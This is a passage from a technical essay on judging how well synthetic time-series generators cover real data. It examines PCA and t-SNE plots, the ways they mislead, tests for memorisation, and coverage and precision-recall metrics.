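Steps 1 to 4 use only the real data, which seems to be common practice. Fulek and Lange-Hegermann fit PCA to the real series and apply the same transformation to the synthetic ones, as does the plotting code in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) does too, though its vectors contain summary features such as trend, seasonality, volatility and outlier frequency instead of raw values. It also uses only the real data to scale these features and replace missing ones. All the generators can then share one set of axes, and they occupy different regions in the resulting figure.

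The alternative is to pool real and generated series before computing μ and C. In the random-walk example, low windows are 20% of the real data but only 10% of the pooled data, so the difference between the groups adds 0.0144 to each entry of C instead of 0.0256. The gap would still be obvious here, but a smaller or less distinct group might no longer show up in the first two components. This is a good reason to fit PCA on real data alone when looking for missing groups.

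Fitting PCA to the pooled real and generated data is better for finding artefacts than fitting it to the real data alone. For example, the faulty generator produces both groups correctly but sets the last value of every window to 0. With axes from the real data alone, this error shifts the high windows by 0.14 on the first axis and 0.20 on the second. The real windows have standard deviations of about 0.13 and 0.08 on those axes, so the two clouds still partly overlap. With pooled data, the last value varies so much that it almost entirely determines the second component, and the real and generated high windows lie about 0.7 apart, more than ten times their standard deviation.

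Pooling gives each generator its own axes, so two plots may look different because the axes changed rather than because one generator covers more of the data.

### t-SNE step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It starts from a random arrangement of points in the plane and moves them until points that are close together mostly represent series that are close in the original space. It has no fixed axes. The p and q below are probabilities for pairs of series and are unrelated to the distributions P and Q.

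1. Measure the distance dᵢⱼ between every two series i and j.
2. For each series i, turn the distances into neighbour probabilities with a bell curve of width σᵢ. The probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other series.
3. Choose each σᵢ so that these probabilities have a preset *perplexity*, which is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits.
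4. Average the two directions: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of series.
5. Give each series a random position yᵢ in the plane. For every pair, compute qᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²), divided by the sum of this expression over all pairs.
6. Move the points step by step to reduce the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

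Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each series. If a series had k equally probable neighbours and no others, its perplexity would be k. Because σᵢ adapts to the surroundings, the bell curve is wider for a series in a sparse region than for one in a dense region. The documentation of Eigenvector, a maker of data analysis software, lists a default perplexity of 30.

Step 5 replaces the bell curve with a function that has a much heavier tail. At a distance of 5, a standard bell curve has fallen to about 0.000004 of its peak, but 1/(1 + 5²) is still about 0.04. The heavier tail helps because a plane has much less room than a 24-dimensional space. A series can have far more neighbours at a moderate distance than would fit around it in the plane, and the heavier tail lets t-SNE place them further away with little increase in its loss.

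In step 6, two points attract each other if their pᵢⱼ is greater than their qᵢⱼ, and repel each other if pᵢⱼ is smaller. The divergence is asymmetric, so placing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to it, while placing unrelated series close together adds little. t-SNE is therefore better at keeping neighbouring series together than at keeping unrelated ones apart.

### Why real and generated series must share one run

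PCA produces a formula that anyone can apply to new series, while standard t-SNE produces only positions for the series included in the run. If an evaluator ran t-SNE separately on the real and generated data, positions in the two plots would not be comparable. A group at the top left of one might be at the bottom right of the other, even if the two datasets were identical.

The solution is to join the real and generated sets, run t-SNE once and colour the points by set afterwards. Both *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* and TSGM, a software library for generating time series, do this. The algorithm never receives the labels, so the two colours mix only if the series are similar.

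A joint run on the random-walk example would contain 1,800 high windows and 200 low ones. Two windows from the same group are typically about 0.23 apart, and two from different groups about 1.96. With a perplexity of 40, each low window has enough close neighbours among the other 199, so the probabilities between the groups are practically zero. The low windows should form a separate cluster of red points. In the rest of the plot, about 22 of a real window's 40 nearest neighbours would be generated.

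In a t-SNE plot, all the series influence each other's positions, so the real points also move when the generator changes. Two plots of the same real data with different generators can look quite different, and a viewer can only compare how well the colours mix in each.

### How to read the plots

The same rules apply to both methods, provided that the plot contains equal numbers of real and generated series:

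| What a region contains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Real and generated points in similar numbers | The generator covers this part of the data |
| Real points only | Missing data |
| Many real points and few generated ones | A mode that the generator produces too rarely |
| Generated points only | Poor fidelity, because no real series look like this |

An empty region means nothing by itself. It matters only if real points lie there and generated ones don't, or the other way round.

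The next step is to look up the series behind the uncovered points. In the random-walk example, the user would find that they all start near 0.3. Being able to find particular series, which a score doesn't allow, may be the most valuable thing about a plot for a user who can collect more data or retrain the model.

The shape of the cloud can also be informative. When Fulek and Lange-Hegermann plotted windows of 100 steps from an electric motor, the PCA plot had a circular pattern, which they attribute to the periodic nature of the data. A little trigonometry explains the circle. A sine wave that starts at phase φ is a mixture of two fixed waves:

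sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ · sin ωt + sin φ · cos ωt.

If those two waves are the principal components, a window's coordinates are proportional to cos φ and sin φ, so each window falls on a circle. A generator that never produced windows starting at certain points of the cycle would leave an arc of the circle uncovered. In this experiment, the plots showed no significant differences between the models, although one model's samples overlapped slightly less with the real data.

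Missing frequencies are harder to see in these plots. *Fully Embedded Time-Series Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) warns that mode collapse over time can be hidden when the time dimension is flattened for analysis. For simulated sine waves, the paper instead uses a Fourier transform to find the strongest frequency in each series, along with its amplitude and phase, and compares histograms of these three numbers. If a generator left out the fast waves, its frequency histogram would be empty at the high frequencies. This works well because a single frequency describes each whole series. The paper uses t-SNE for stock prices and energy data, which a single frequency can't describe.

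### TimeGAN's plots

Yoon and colleagues published t-SNE plots for seven generators on two datasets, the simulated sine waves and Stocks. Each row of the figure shows a dataset and each column a generator, with real series in red and generated ones in blue. They concluded that TimeGAN's series overlapped markedly better with the real ones than the other generators' did. The PCA plots are in the supplement.

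The paper describes the data preparation only as "flattening the temporal dimension". That could mean joining all the values in a window, which would turn a Stocks window of 24 days and six features into a vector of 144 numbers. *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*, which adapts the published code, instead averages the features at each time step, so every window becomes a vector of 24 numbers. For Energy, this reduces 672 numbers to 24.

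For series with one feature, the two procedures are identical. With several features, averaging can make one group indistinguishable from another. If one feature rises while another falls by the same amount, their average stays level, and the window looks the same as one in which neither feature moves. TSGM offers averaging as an option but does not use it by default.

*TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* plots at most 1,000 real and 1,000 generated series. For Stocks, that is 27% of the 3,661 real windows. A group that makes up 1% of the real data would have about ten points. The code runs t-SNE with a perplexity of 40 for 300 iterations, while Eigenvector's software allows up to 1,000 iterations by default. The code also makes the points mostly transparent and draws the generated ones on top of the real ones.

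TimeGAN's discriminative score of 0.102 on Stocks is compatible with a generator that misses a fifth of the data. If Yoon and colleagues used similar settings for their plot, a missing fifth that formed a distinct group would have appeared as about 200 red points apart from the blue ones. They saw no such group, so the plot is evidence against a gap of that kind. It is much weaker evidence against many small gaps, or against differences that disappear when the features are averaged.

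### Gaps in published plots

Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Compositionality in Time Series*, created new intensive care records by exchanging segments that occur in similar contexts in real records. They compared this method with CutMix, which served in their study as a randomised version of the same idea. In a PCA plot of data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, CutMix covered the main region of the real data, but the new method reached the outlying regions better.

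The scores were consistent with the plot. The discriminative score, where lower is better, was 0.384 for CutMix and 0.301 or 0.306 for two versions of the new method. A forecaster trained on CutMix data had roughly 10% more error on real records than one trained on real data, compared with 1% to 1.5% more for the new method. The plot added to the scores by indicating where CutMix fell short.

A second plot in the same paper is harder to interpret. Both versions of the new method show a distinct gap on the right, which is blurred for CutMix. Hagmann and colleagues don't make clear whether the real records have this gap too. If the real records have it, the new method has reproduced a feature of the data and CutMix has put records where none belong. If they don't, the new method is missing part of the data.

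Generated data can overlap better with real data in a t-SNE plot when the generator begins to cover a missing group or when it stops producing unrealistic series. *Preserving Temporal Dynamics in Time Series Generation* (2026) compares t-SNE plots of the output of several GANs before and after a correction. The original output deviates noticeably from the real data, and the corrected output overlaps with it much better. To tell which change improved the overlap, one has to check whether the isolated points in the earlier plots were real or generated.

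PCA and t-SNE plots of the same data can also differ. *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications* (2026) examines flight delays at London Heathrow, with 24 values per series. The PCA plot shows slight differences between real and generated series, and the t-SNE plot shows much clearer ones. The paper concludes that neither TimeGAN nor TimeVAE, another generative model, captured the real distribution. One likely reason the plots differ is that t-SNE uses all 24 values to find neighbours, whereas a PCA plot discards every difference outside its two components.

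The same two models can look nearly perfect on other data. *TimeVAE* (Desai, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reported discriminative scores of 0.009 for TimeVAE and 0.011 for TimeGAN on daily stock data. The stock and Heathrow datasets have little in common, so these scores don't contradict the Heathrow result, but they are a reason to make a new plot for every dataset.

There seem to be few clear published examples of a model scoring well while its plot shows a gap, perhaps because researchers mostly use plots to support their scores. However, a different kind of plot revealed a flaw in a generator whose individual series looked convincing.

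*Visual Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks for Time Series Data* (2020) describes a machine learning expert who examined a GAN whose output was smooth and realistic. In a display of the distribution of values at each time step, the expert noticed that the generated data differed from the real data. The expert then looked at individual series, saw that they all stayed too close to the median of the real data, and recognised this as mode collapse. The expert next examined a second model trained with minibatch discrimination, a technique that lets the discriminator compare several samples at once. This model reproduced the distribution much better and also generated a type of series that is rare in the real data.

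## When do the plots mislead?

A plot can hide a group that the generator misses, or show a gap in coverage that doesn't exist. Most of these errors have a known cause and are easy to fix. Copies of the training data are the exception, because no plot of real against generated series can reliably reveal them.

### A faint ripple in a PCA plot

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, but a missing group may differ from the others in a direction with little variance. Suppose all the real windows are random walks that start at 0.7, and 20% of them also have a ripple that alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 from one step to the next. The ripple doesn't change a window's average level. The generator reproduces the plain windows perfectly but never produces a ripple, so its coverage is again 0.8.

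In a line chart the ripple is obvious, because it moves the series by 0.04 at every step, four times the standard deviation of a random step. Its contribution to the variance is small, though:

0.2 × 0.8 × 24 × 0.02² ≈ 0.0015.

The random walk has a variance of about 0.022 along its first principal component and 0.0025 along its second. The first two components therefore still describe slow movements, and together they explain about 85% of the variance. The ripple shifts a window by less than 0.01 on these axes, while the windows have standard deviations of about 0.15 and 0.05 along them. If 1,000 real windows were plotted with the generated ones, the 200 real windows from the missing group would be scattered among the generated windows, so the coverage would look complete.

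The third component is almost exactly the ripple. The two groups are about 0.1 apart on it, more than ten times the spread within each group, so a plot of the third component against the first would show the gap. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from the genetic data of 3,450 people. The first two components explained only 5.8% of the variance, and a group that overlapped with others when plotted on those two was separate along the third.

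Another remedy is to run PCA on computed features, as *Mix, Don't Pick* does. Its features include autocorrelation, and it standardises them all, so a pattern can affect the plot even if its amplitude is small. In this example, the correlation between one step and the next is about 0 for plain windows and about −0.9 for rippled ones. But this only works for patterns that one of the chosen features captures.

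Fulek and Lange-Hegermann mention a related limitation, that PCA doesn't account for dependencies over time. Rearranging the 24 time steps in the same way in every window would change neither the PCA plot nor the distances that t-SNE uses. Both methods compare windows value by value at fixed time steps, so two windows with the same ripple can look very different if one starts with an upward move and the other with a downward one. Ignoring their random steps, these two windows are twice as far apart as either is from a window with no ripple. Autocorrelations and frequency spectra largely avoid this problem.

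### Evened-out densities in t-SNE

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. The clusters were about the same size in the plots because t-SNE adapts to the density around each point, expanding dense regions and contracting sparse ones.

This can make a mode look well covered when the generator produces it too rarely. Suppose a cluster contains 200 real series and only 20 generated ones. t-SNE spaces the 220 points fairly evenly, so almost every real point has a generated one nearby. Someone looking for patches containing only real points would find none. Counting the points of each colour in the cluster would still reveal the ten-to-one ratio.

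A group that the generator misses entirely looks smaller on the plot than it should. If a cluster's area is roughly proportional to its number of points, a group that makes up a fifth of the real data takes up a fifth of the plot when the generator covers it, but only a tenth when it doesn't, because the generated half of the group's points is absent.

t-SNE can also hide a lack of variety within a mode. Wattenberg and colleagues placed a tight group of 75 points inside another group of 75 that was 50 times as spread out. The plot greatly exaggerated the size of the tight group. A generator that produced only slight variations on one typical series could therefore seem to produce a whole cluster of different ones. A PCA plot of the same data is a useful check, because PCA doesn't stretch dense regions.

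### Clusters and gaps that depend on the settings

The distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are unreliable too. Wattenberg and colleagues used three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed this difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret such distances anyway.

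Low perplexities can also produce clusters in plots of data that has none. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 points of pure noise at a perplexity of 2, the points seemed to form dramatic clusters. Readers could easily mistake clumps like these for missing modes. If 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points from the same distribution fell into 400 random clumps of five, about 12 clumps would contain only real points by chance.

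The number of iterations also affects the plot. Wattenberg and colleagues ran most of their examples for 5,000 steps and found that stopping too early can make clusters look pinched. *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* runs only 300 iterations using scikit-learn, which by default exaggerates the attraction between neighbours for the first 250, leaving 50 for the actual objective. The code also sets no random seed, so each run can produce a different picture, and a researcher could choose the one that looks best.

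The remedy is to run t-SNE until the plot stops changing, repeat it with several seeds and perplexities, and trust only the gaps that appear every time. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend varying the perplexity, but advise leaving the technical settings at their defaults in most cases.

Even a stable gap may be tiny in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that two perfectly separated clusters in a t-SNE plot can come from data in which all the distances are almost equal. The proof uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. Adding C multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the neighbour probabilities by exp(−C/(2σᵢ²)), which cancels out. If C is very large, the differences between the distances become negligible relative to the distances themselves, but t-SNE draws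 the same clusters.

When real and generated points separate in a t-SNE plot, it helps to measure how large the difference is. In *Generation of synthetic delay time series for air transport applications*, t-SNE showed much clearer differences than PCA for flight delays at London Heathrow. A classifier trained to distinguish real series from those generated by TimeVAE had a median accuracy above 0.70 at every airport in the study. The total variation distance between real and generated series must then be at least about 0.4, so t-SNE had not simply exaggerated a trivial difference.

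t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues plotted 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions, then added a single point at the overall average. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the average can be closer to most points than any of their real neighbours, so t-SNE pulls everything towards it. A generator that sometimes produced a bland average of all the series might have the same effect, at least on data with many independent dimensions.

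### Outliers that blend in

The result that matters most for coverage is Bergam and colleagues' proof that no t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the data. t-SNE gives every point a minimum total attraction to the rest, so even an extreme outlier ends up fairly close to at least one other point.

In a test on financial data with 5,050 points, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate points. If a generator had learned only the legitimate behaviour, its output would probably have surrounded the frauds in the t-SNE plot, making the missing group look covered. Rare and extreme series are often the ones a user most needs, so a t-SNE plot alone is a poor way to check for them.

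### Rare groups in a sample of 1,000

Many plots show only part of the data. The t-SNE function in the *GenTS* benchmark's gents package uses 1,000 samples by default, which is also the limit in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*.

If a group makes up a share s of the real data, a random sample of 1,000 series contains 1,000 × s series from that group on average, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰.

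| Share of the real data | Expected points among 1,000 | Chance of no points | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | about 900 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% | about 1,800 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 14% | about 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | about 9,200 |

These figures are for a very large dataset. Stocks has only 3,661 windows, so a 0.1% group contains about four, and a plot of 1,000 windows has about a 28% chance of including none of them.

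Even when a plot shows a few real points from a rare group, the lack of generated points nearby may be due to chance. If a perfect generator places one point in that region on average, it will place none there 37% of the time. If the average is three points, the chance of none falls to 5%.

Drawing styles can make rare groups even harder to see. Transparent points work well in crowded regions, but an isolated one is faint. *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* draws points at 20% opacity, so ten generated points on top of a real one leave only about 11% of its colour visible. TSGM uses 25% opacity and very small markers by default. De Bodt and colleagues recommend either drawing larger groups first, so they don't cover smaller ones, or randomising the order.

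The best solution is to plot all the data. If that makes the plot too crowded, the evaluator can plot every series from the groups they care about and a random sample of the rest, using the same selection rule for real and generated series.

### Averages over several features

*TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* averages the features before plotting, which discards the relations between them. If a generator swapped the highest and lowest price in every window from Stocks, the averages would not change, and neither plot could show the error.

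Averaging also shrinks any difference that is limited to one feature. In the Energy dataset, a group that differs from the others in only one of the 28 features differs by 1/28 as much in the average. Ordinary variation in the other 27 features can easily hide a difference that small.

Joining all the values of a window into one vector keeps this information, but a group that differs in one feature may still not appear in the first two principal components. Plotting each feature separately avoids this but doesn't show relations between features. The evaluator can check these by adding the correlation between each pair of features to the vector.

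### Copies of the training data

A generator that returned exact copies of its training series would produce an almost perfect plot, with a generated point on top of nearly every real one. A reader couldn't tell from the plot whether the generator had copied the data or learned the distribution. Near-copies can also look the same as new series of the same kind, because each dot covers an area.

The Heathrow study checks how closely the generated series resemble the originals by computing each one's correlation with every original series and keeping the highest value. TimeVAE and TimeGAN both had high correlations, and the study concludes that TimeVAE's output was only a slightly modified version of the originals. The classifier could still recognise TimeVAE's output, so a generator can stay close to its training data without matching the distribution.

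Delays at one airport may follow a similar pattern every day, so a high correlation doesn't prove copying. Interpreting the correlation requires a baseline, such as the highest correlation between each new real series and the training data.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turned this idea into an exact test and tried it on images. The evaluator sets aside a random part of the real data before training. After training, the evaluator counts the generated samples that are near-duplicates of training samples and subtracts the number that are near-duplicates of held-out samples. If the model hasn't memorised anything, a training sample is no more likely than a held-out one to have near-duplicates among the generated samples. A permutation test on the labels "training" and "held-out" therefore shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

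Copying fell sharply as the training set grew. Majhi and Bagchi drew 500 samples from each of several small diffusion models. With 100 training images, 483 of the samples were copies, compared with 401 for 200 images, 103 for 500, and 2 for 1,000. The exact numbers won't carry over to time series, but they are a reason to be suspicious of a perfect plot from a generator trained on few examples.

Partial coverage can look like copying if the test lacks a proper baseline. One older test checks whether generated samples are closer to the training data than held-out samples are. When Majhi and Bagchi applied it to 24 generators that reproduced almost nothing, it wrongly flagged 10 of them as copying. A generator that produces only typical examples will usually be flagged even if it has copied nothing, because typical examples are close to all the real data. Majhi and Bagchi's count of near-duplicates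 wrongly flagged none of the 24.

Time series need extra care, because a copy of a training window would also resemble any held-out window that overlaps with it. Holding out whole periods separates the training and held-out sets better, but the test is then no longer exact, because the periods may differ for other reasons. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation separately from similarity, and compares generated series with real data from a later period as well as with the training data.

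### Judging by eye

Plots have no set threshold for deciding whether a generator passes. *A Diffusion Model for Regular Time Series Generation from Irregular Data* (2025) reports a "high degree of overlap" between real and generated points in its t-SNE plots. That may well be right, but another reader could call the same overlap moderate. Stenger and colleagues left two visual methods out of their ranking of measures because they considered them "difficult to assess objectively".

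User studies suggest that such disagreements occur. According to de Bodt and colleagues' review, novices prefer plots with gradual structures, while experts adapt their preference to the dataset. People also tend to choose plots that catch the eye, especially ones with clearly separated classes. De Bodt and colleagues conclude that a plot can suggest a hypothesis but shouldn't be the basis for a definitive claim.

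Colouring the points by a known group makes the judgement easier, because the viewer can check each group in turn. The gents package and TSGM both support this, though TSGM's function handles only two classes. If the series have no labels, the viewer can colour the points by a computed quantity instead. In the ripple example, colouring by the correlation between successive steps would mark the 200 rippled windows even in a plot of the first two principal components, and no generated point would have that colour.

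### Testing the plot on real data

The simplest baseline is a plot of real data against real data. The evaluator splits the real series into two random halves, colours them as if one half were generated, and plots them with the same settings and number of points as the actual comparison. Any gaps in this plot are due to chance or the plotting method, so similar gaps in the actual comparison are not evidence against the generator.

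When windows overlap, a random split makes this baseline too good, because almost every window in one half has a near-duplicate in the other. Splitting the data into separate blocks of time avoids the duplicates. But if prices rose over the years, the price ranges of an early block and a late one would barely overlap, so a better split assigns many short blocks alternately to the two halves and discards the windows that cross a boundary.

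A *line-up* turns the baseline into a test. The evaluator makes 19 plots of real data against real data, hides the generator's plot among them, and asks someone who hasn't seen any of them to pick the odd one out. If the generator is perfect and the baseline plots are fair, the chance of picking its plot is 1 in 20. A correct choice is therefore evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level, although the viewer still has to work out whether the generator misses part of the data or has poor fidelity.

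A line-up can't show whether a plot is able to reveal a particular gap. The evaluator can test this by removing a known group from one half of the real data and plotting what remains against the complete other half. The group could be the rarest class, the most volatile 1% of series or all the records from one customer. If the gap doesn't stand out, the same plot can't be expected to reveal it in a generator's output. In the ripple example, the plot would fail this test with the first two principal components and pass with the third. Repeating the test with smaller and smaller groups shows roughly how large a missing group must be for someone to notice it.

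## Can coverage be measured with a number instead?

People have to judge plots by eye, so researchers have looked for a number that falls as a model covers less of the data. One approach gets more information out of the classifier behind the discriminative score. Another counts how many real samples have generated samples nearby. Both can estimate coverage, but the first depends heavily on the classifier and the second on how distance is measured.

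### Judging several samples together

In the random-walk example, 20% of real windows start near 0.3, and the generator never produces any of these. A classifier given one window at a time can identify only those windows as real with certainty. If it is given four real windows at once, it can identify the group as real with certainty 59% of the time, because the chance that at least one of the four starts near 0.3 is 1 − 0.8⁴.

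Lin and colleagues call this method *packing*. The classifier receives m samples, either all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack one label. Packing changes only the classifier's input layer, which has to accept m samples instead of one.

If a generator misses a share of the data and is otherwise perfect, the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated packs is 1 − cᵐ. Lin and colleagues prove that this is the fastest possible growth. No pair of distributions with a TV of τ for single samples can have a TV above 1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ for packs of m. Their two example generators, which have the same TV for single samples, therefore separate as the packs get larger:

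| Samples per pack | TV if a fifth of the data is missing | TV if the generator covers everything unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Packing also makes the classifier's decisions less sensitive to small training errors. The ideal output for a single window near 0.7 is 0.44, so a small error can push the actual output over the 0.5 threshold. For a pack of four such windows, the ideal output is 0.29, which is farther below the threshold.

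Larger packs leave fewer test cases, which raises the standard error, but the score can rise by a larger factor. If 5% of the data is missing and the test set has 400 windows, packs of four raise the ideal discriminative score from 0.025 to 0.093, while the standard error only doubles, from 0.025 to 0.05. The classifier also has fewer separate packs to learn from, but the evaluator can reshuffle the training windows into new packs as often as needed.

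Lin and colleagues developed packing for training GANs, not for scoring them. In one experiment, they used images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. A GAN with deliberately small networks produced 314 of the combinations on average. It produced 928 with packs of two and 966 with packs of four. A packed classifier can evidently detect missing modes well enough to make a generator produce them.

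However, TV can grow rapidly with m even when no data are missing. Suppose another generator covers everything in the right proportions, but a fifth of its output is unrealistic. Its TV also grows as 1 − 0.8ᵐ, because now the generated packs, rather than the real ones, contain samples that reveal their source. To distinguish these two generators, the evaluator has to look at the classifier's two kinds of error separately.

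### Precision and recall as a curve

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed such a separation in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), because a single score can't capture different kinds of failure. *Precision* describes how much of the generated distribution Q is realistic, and *recall* how much of the real distribution P the generator covers. A precision of α and a recall of β are possible together if some probability distribution μ fits inside both:

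P ≥ βμ and Q ≥ αμ.

The distribution μ makes up a share β of the real data and a share α of the generated data. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, and the best pairs form a curve.

Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, connected this curve to the errors of a classifier. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, restate the result as follows. For any weight λ above 0,

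α = the minimum over all classifiers of λ × (share of real samples labelled "generated") + (share of generated samples labelled "real"),

and β = α/λ. Varying λ traces out the curve. At λ = 1, both numbers equal 1 − TV, so the usual accuracy corresponds to a single point. Three generators with a TV of 0.2 all pass through the point where precision and recall are 0.8, but the rest of their curves differ:

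| Generator | Highest precision | Highest recall | Precision at highest recall | Recall at highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a fifth of the data | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A fifth of the output is unrealistic | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Covers everything unevenly | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

The highest recall measures coverage in the sense of support, the region where Q can produce samples. The uneven generator has perfect highest recall and highest precision, which Sykes and colleagues warn can happen whenever two distributions share a support, so these two values aren't enough. Its precision at full recall is only 0.6, because it produces half of the range only 60% as often as it should.

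A ROC curve, which plots the share of real samples recognised against the share of generated samples mistaken for real, contains the same information. For the generator that misses a fifth of the data, the ideal curve rises vertically from 0 to 0.2, because the classifier can recognise the missing fifth without mistaking any generated sample for real. Lin and colleagues treat a steep start like this as the sign of severe mode collapse. If a fifth of the output is unrealistic instead, the curve is flat at the top over the last fifth of its width. TV is the height at which a tangent with a slope of 1 meets the vertical axis.

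These curves are harder to estimate than to define. The 2018 method sorts real and generated samples into clusters and compares the clusters. Simon and colleagues train a neural network for each point on the curve, which takes a lot of computation. Sykes and colleagues replace the networks with simple classifiers that compare how many real and generated samples lie near a given point. They prove that, with a suitable number of neighbours, the estimate approaches the true curve on average as the number of samples grows. They also derive an error bound for a related method, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

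A limited classifier makes more errors than the best possible one, so the estimated curve looks better than it should. Apart from sampling error, estimated recall is too high, just as estimated total variation distance is too low.

### Finding the missing region

Real windows with classifier outputs near 1 suggest that the model is missing a group. To estimate the group's size, the evaluator can choose a threshold on one part of the held-out data and count the windows above it in another part. In the random-walk example, with an ideal classifier and 200 real and 200 generated windows in the second part, about 40 real windows and no generated ones would be above the threshold. The estimated real share of this region would then be about 20%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The generated share could still be as high as 1.5%, since at that share a sample of 200 would have no windows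 in the region about 5% of the time. These two shares give numbers for (ε, δ)-mode collapse, and the evaluator can inspect the 40 windows. Choosing the threshold on the same windows would exaggerate the difference, because the evaluator would be selecting the region where the samples happen to differ most.

### Counting neighbours

The other approach turns every series into an embedding and checks which real samples have generated samples close by, without training a classifier to separate the two sets. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) shows that most of these measures estimate the end points of a precision–recall curve, so the two approaches are closely related.

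"Close by" needs a definition, and the usual one adapts to the data. Around each sample, the evaluator draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, summarise the main measures:

- *Improved precision* is the share of generated samples that lie in at least one real sample's ball.
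- *Improved recall* is the share of real samples that lie in at least one generated sample's ball.
- *Coverage*, as the name of a measure, is the share of real samples whose own ball contains at least one generated sample.

A small example with k = 1 shows how these measures work. Suppose each window's embedding is just its starting level. The real levels are 0.30, 0.32, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.73, and the generated ones are 0.67, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.77. The generator misses the two low windows, so the correct coverage for this sample is 3/5.

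| Real level | Distance to nearest real level | Ball | Generated levels inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.32 | none |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.34 | none |
| 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.71, 0.74 |

Three of the five balls contain a generated level, so coverage is 0.6. For improved recall, the balls are centered on the generated levels instead. The ball around 0.69 spans 0.67 to 0.71 and contains the real levels 0.68 and 0.70. The ball around 0.74 spans 0.71 to 0.77 and contains the real level 0.73. No ball reaches the two low windows, so recall is also 0.6.

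Small changes can make both measures misleading. If the generator produces an absurd level of 0.05 instead of 0.77, the nearest other generated level is 0.67, so the ball around 0.05 has a radius of 0.62 and contains both low windows. This raises recall to 1 even though the generator got worse. Coverage stays at 0.6 because its balls depend only on the real data. Naeem and colleagues proposed coverage partly for this reason.

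Coverage can also be misleading when a group is very small. If the real sample contained 0.30 but not 0.32, the ball around 0.30 would reach to 0.68 and contain the generated level 0.67. Coverage would then be 1, although the low group is still missing. In general, a group needs more than k members in the real sample, or the balls around its members will extend into other groups.

Coverage also doesn't reveal when a model generates a group too rarely. If the generator produces 0.31 instead of 0.77, that one value lies in the balls around both low real windows, so coverage rises to 1, even though low windows make up only a fifth of the generated sample and two fifths of the real one.

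With larger samples, one can calculate the expected coverage. If the generator is perfect, each of a real sample's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. With k = 5, the chance that all five are real is 1/32, so a perfect generator has a coverage of about 0.97. In the random-walk example with the low group missing, the same reasoning gives 0.79, very close to the true 0.8. If 5% of the output falls in the low group, coverage rises to about 0.92, although the two distributions share only 85% of their probability.

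### The digit-dropping test

*β-recall* was an early attempt to make recall sensitive to rare modes. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* defines it as the fraction of real samples covered by the most typical fraction β of generated samples. If β is 0.9, the least typical tenth of the generated samples is excluded, so a stray sample counts for little. Ideally, β-recall equals β at every value of β. The *integrated* version summarises deviations from this ideal in a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

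The paper tested integrated β-recall on sets of generated digits in which zeros gradually replace all the others. Integrated β-recall fell as the zeros increased, while the matching fidelity measure correctly did not. Standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits were gone. FID and another distance between distributions also got worse, but neither could show whether the problem was quality or variety.

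The paper also applied these measures to time series, using a recurrent network to turn each series into a vector. The data came from a 16-entry competition to generate intensive care records. The winner had just added random noise to the real records. Its entry scored well on precision and recall, and only a separate measure detected the copying. High recall, like a perfect plot, can therefore come from copying the training data.

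### Distances that don't give a missing share

Context-FID and DMD-GEN also produce a number, but neither estimates how much of the data is missing.

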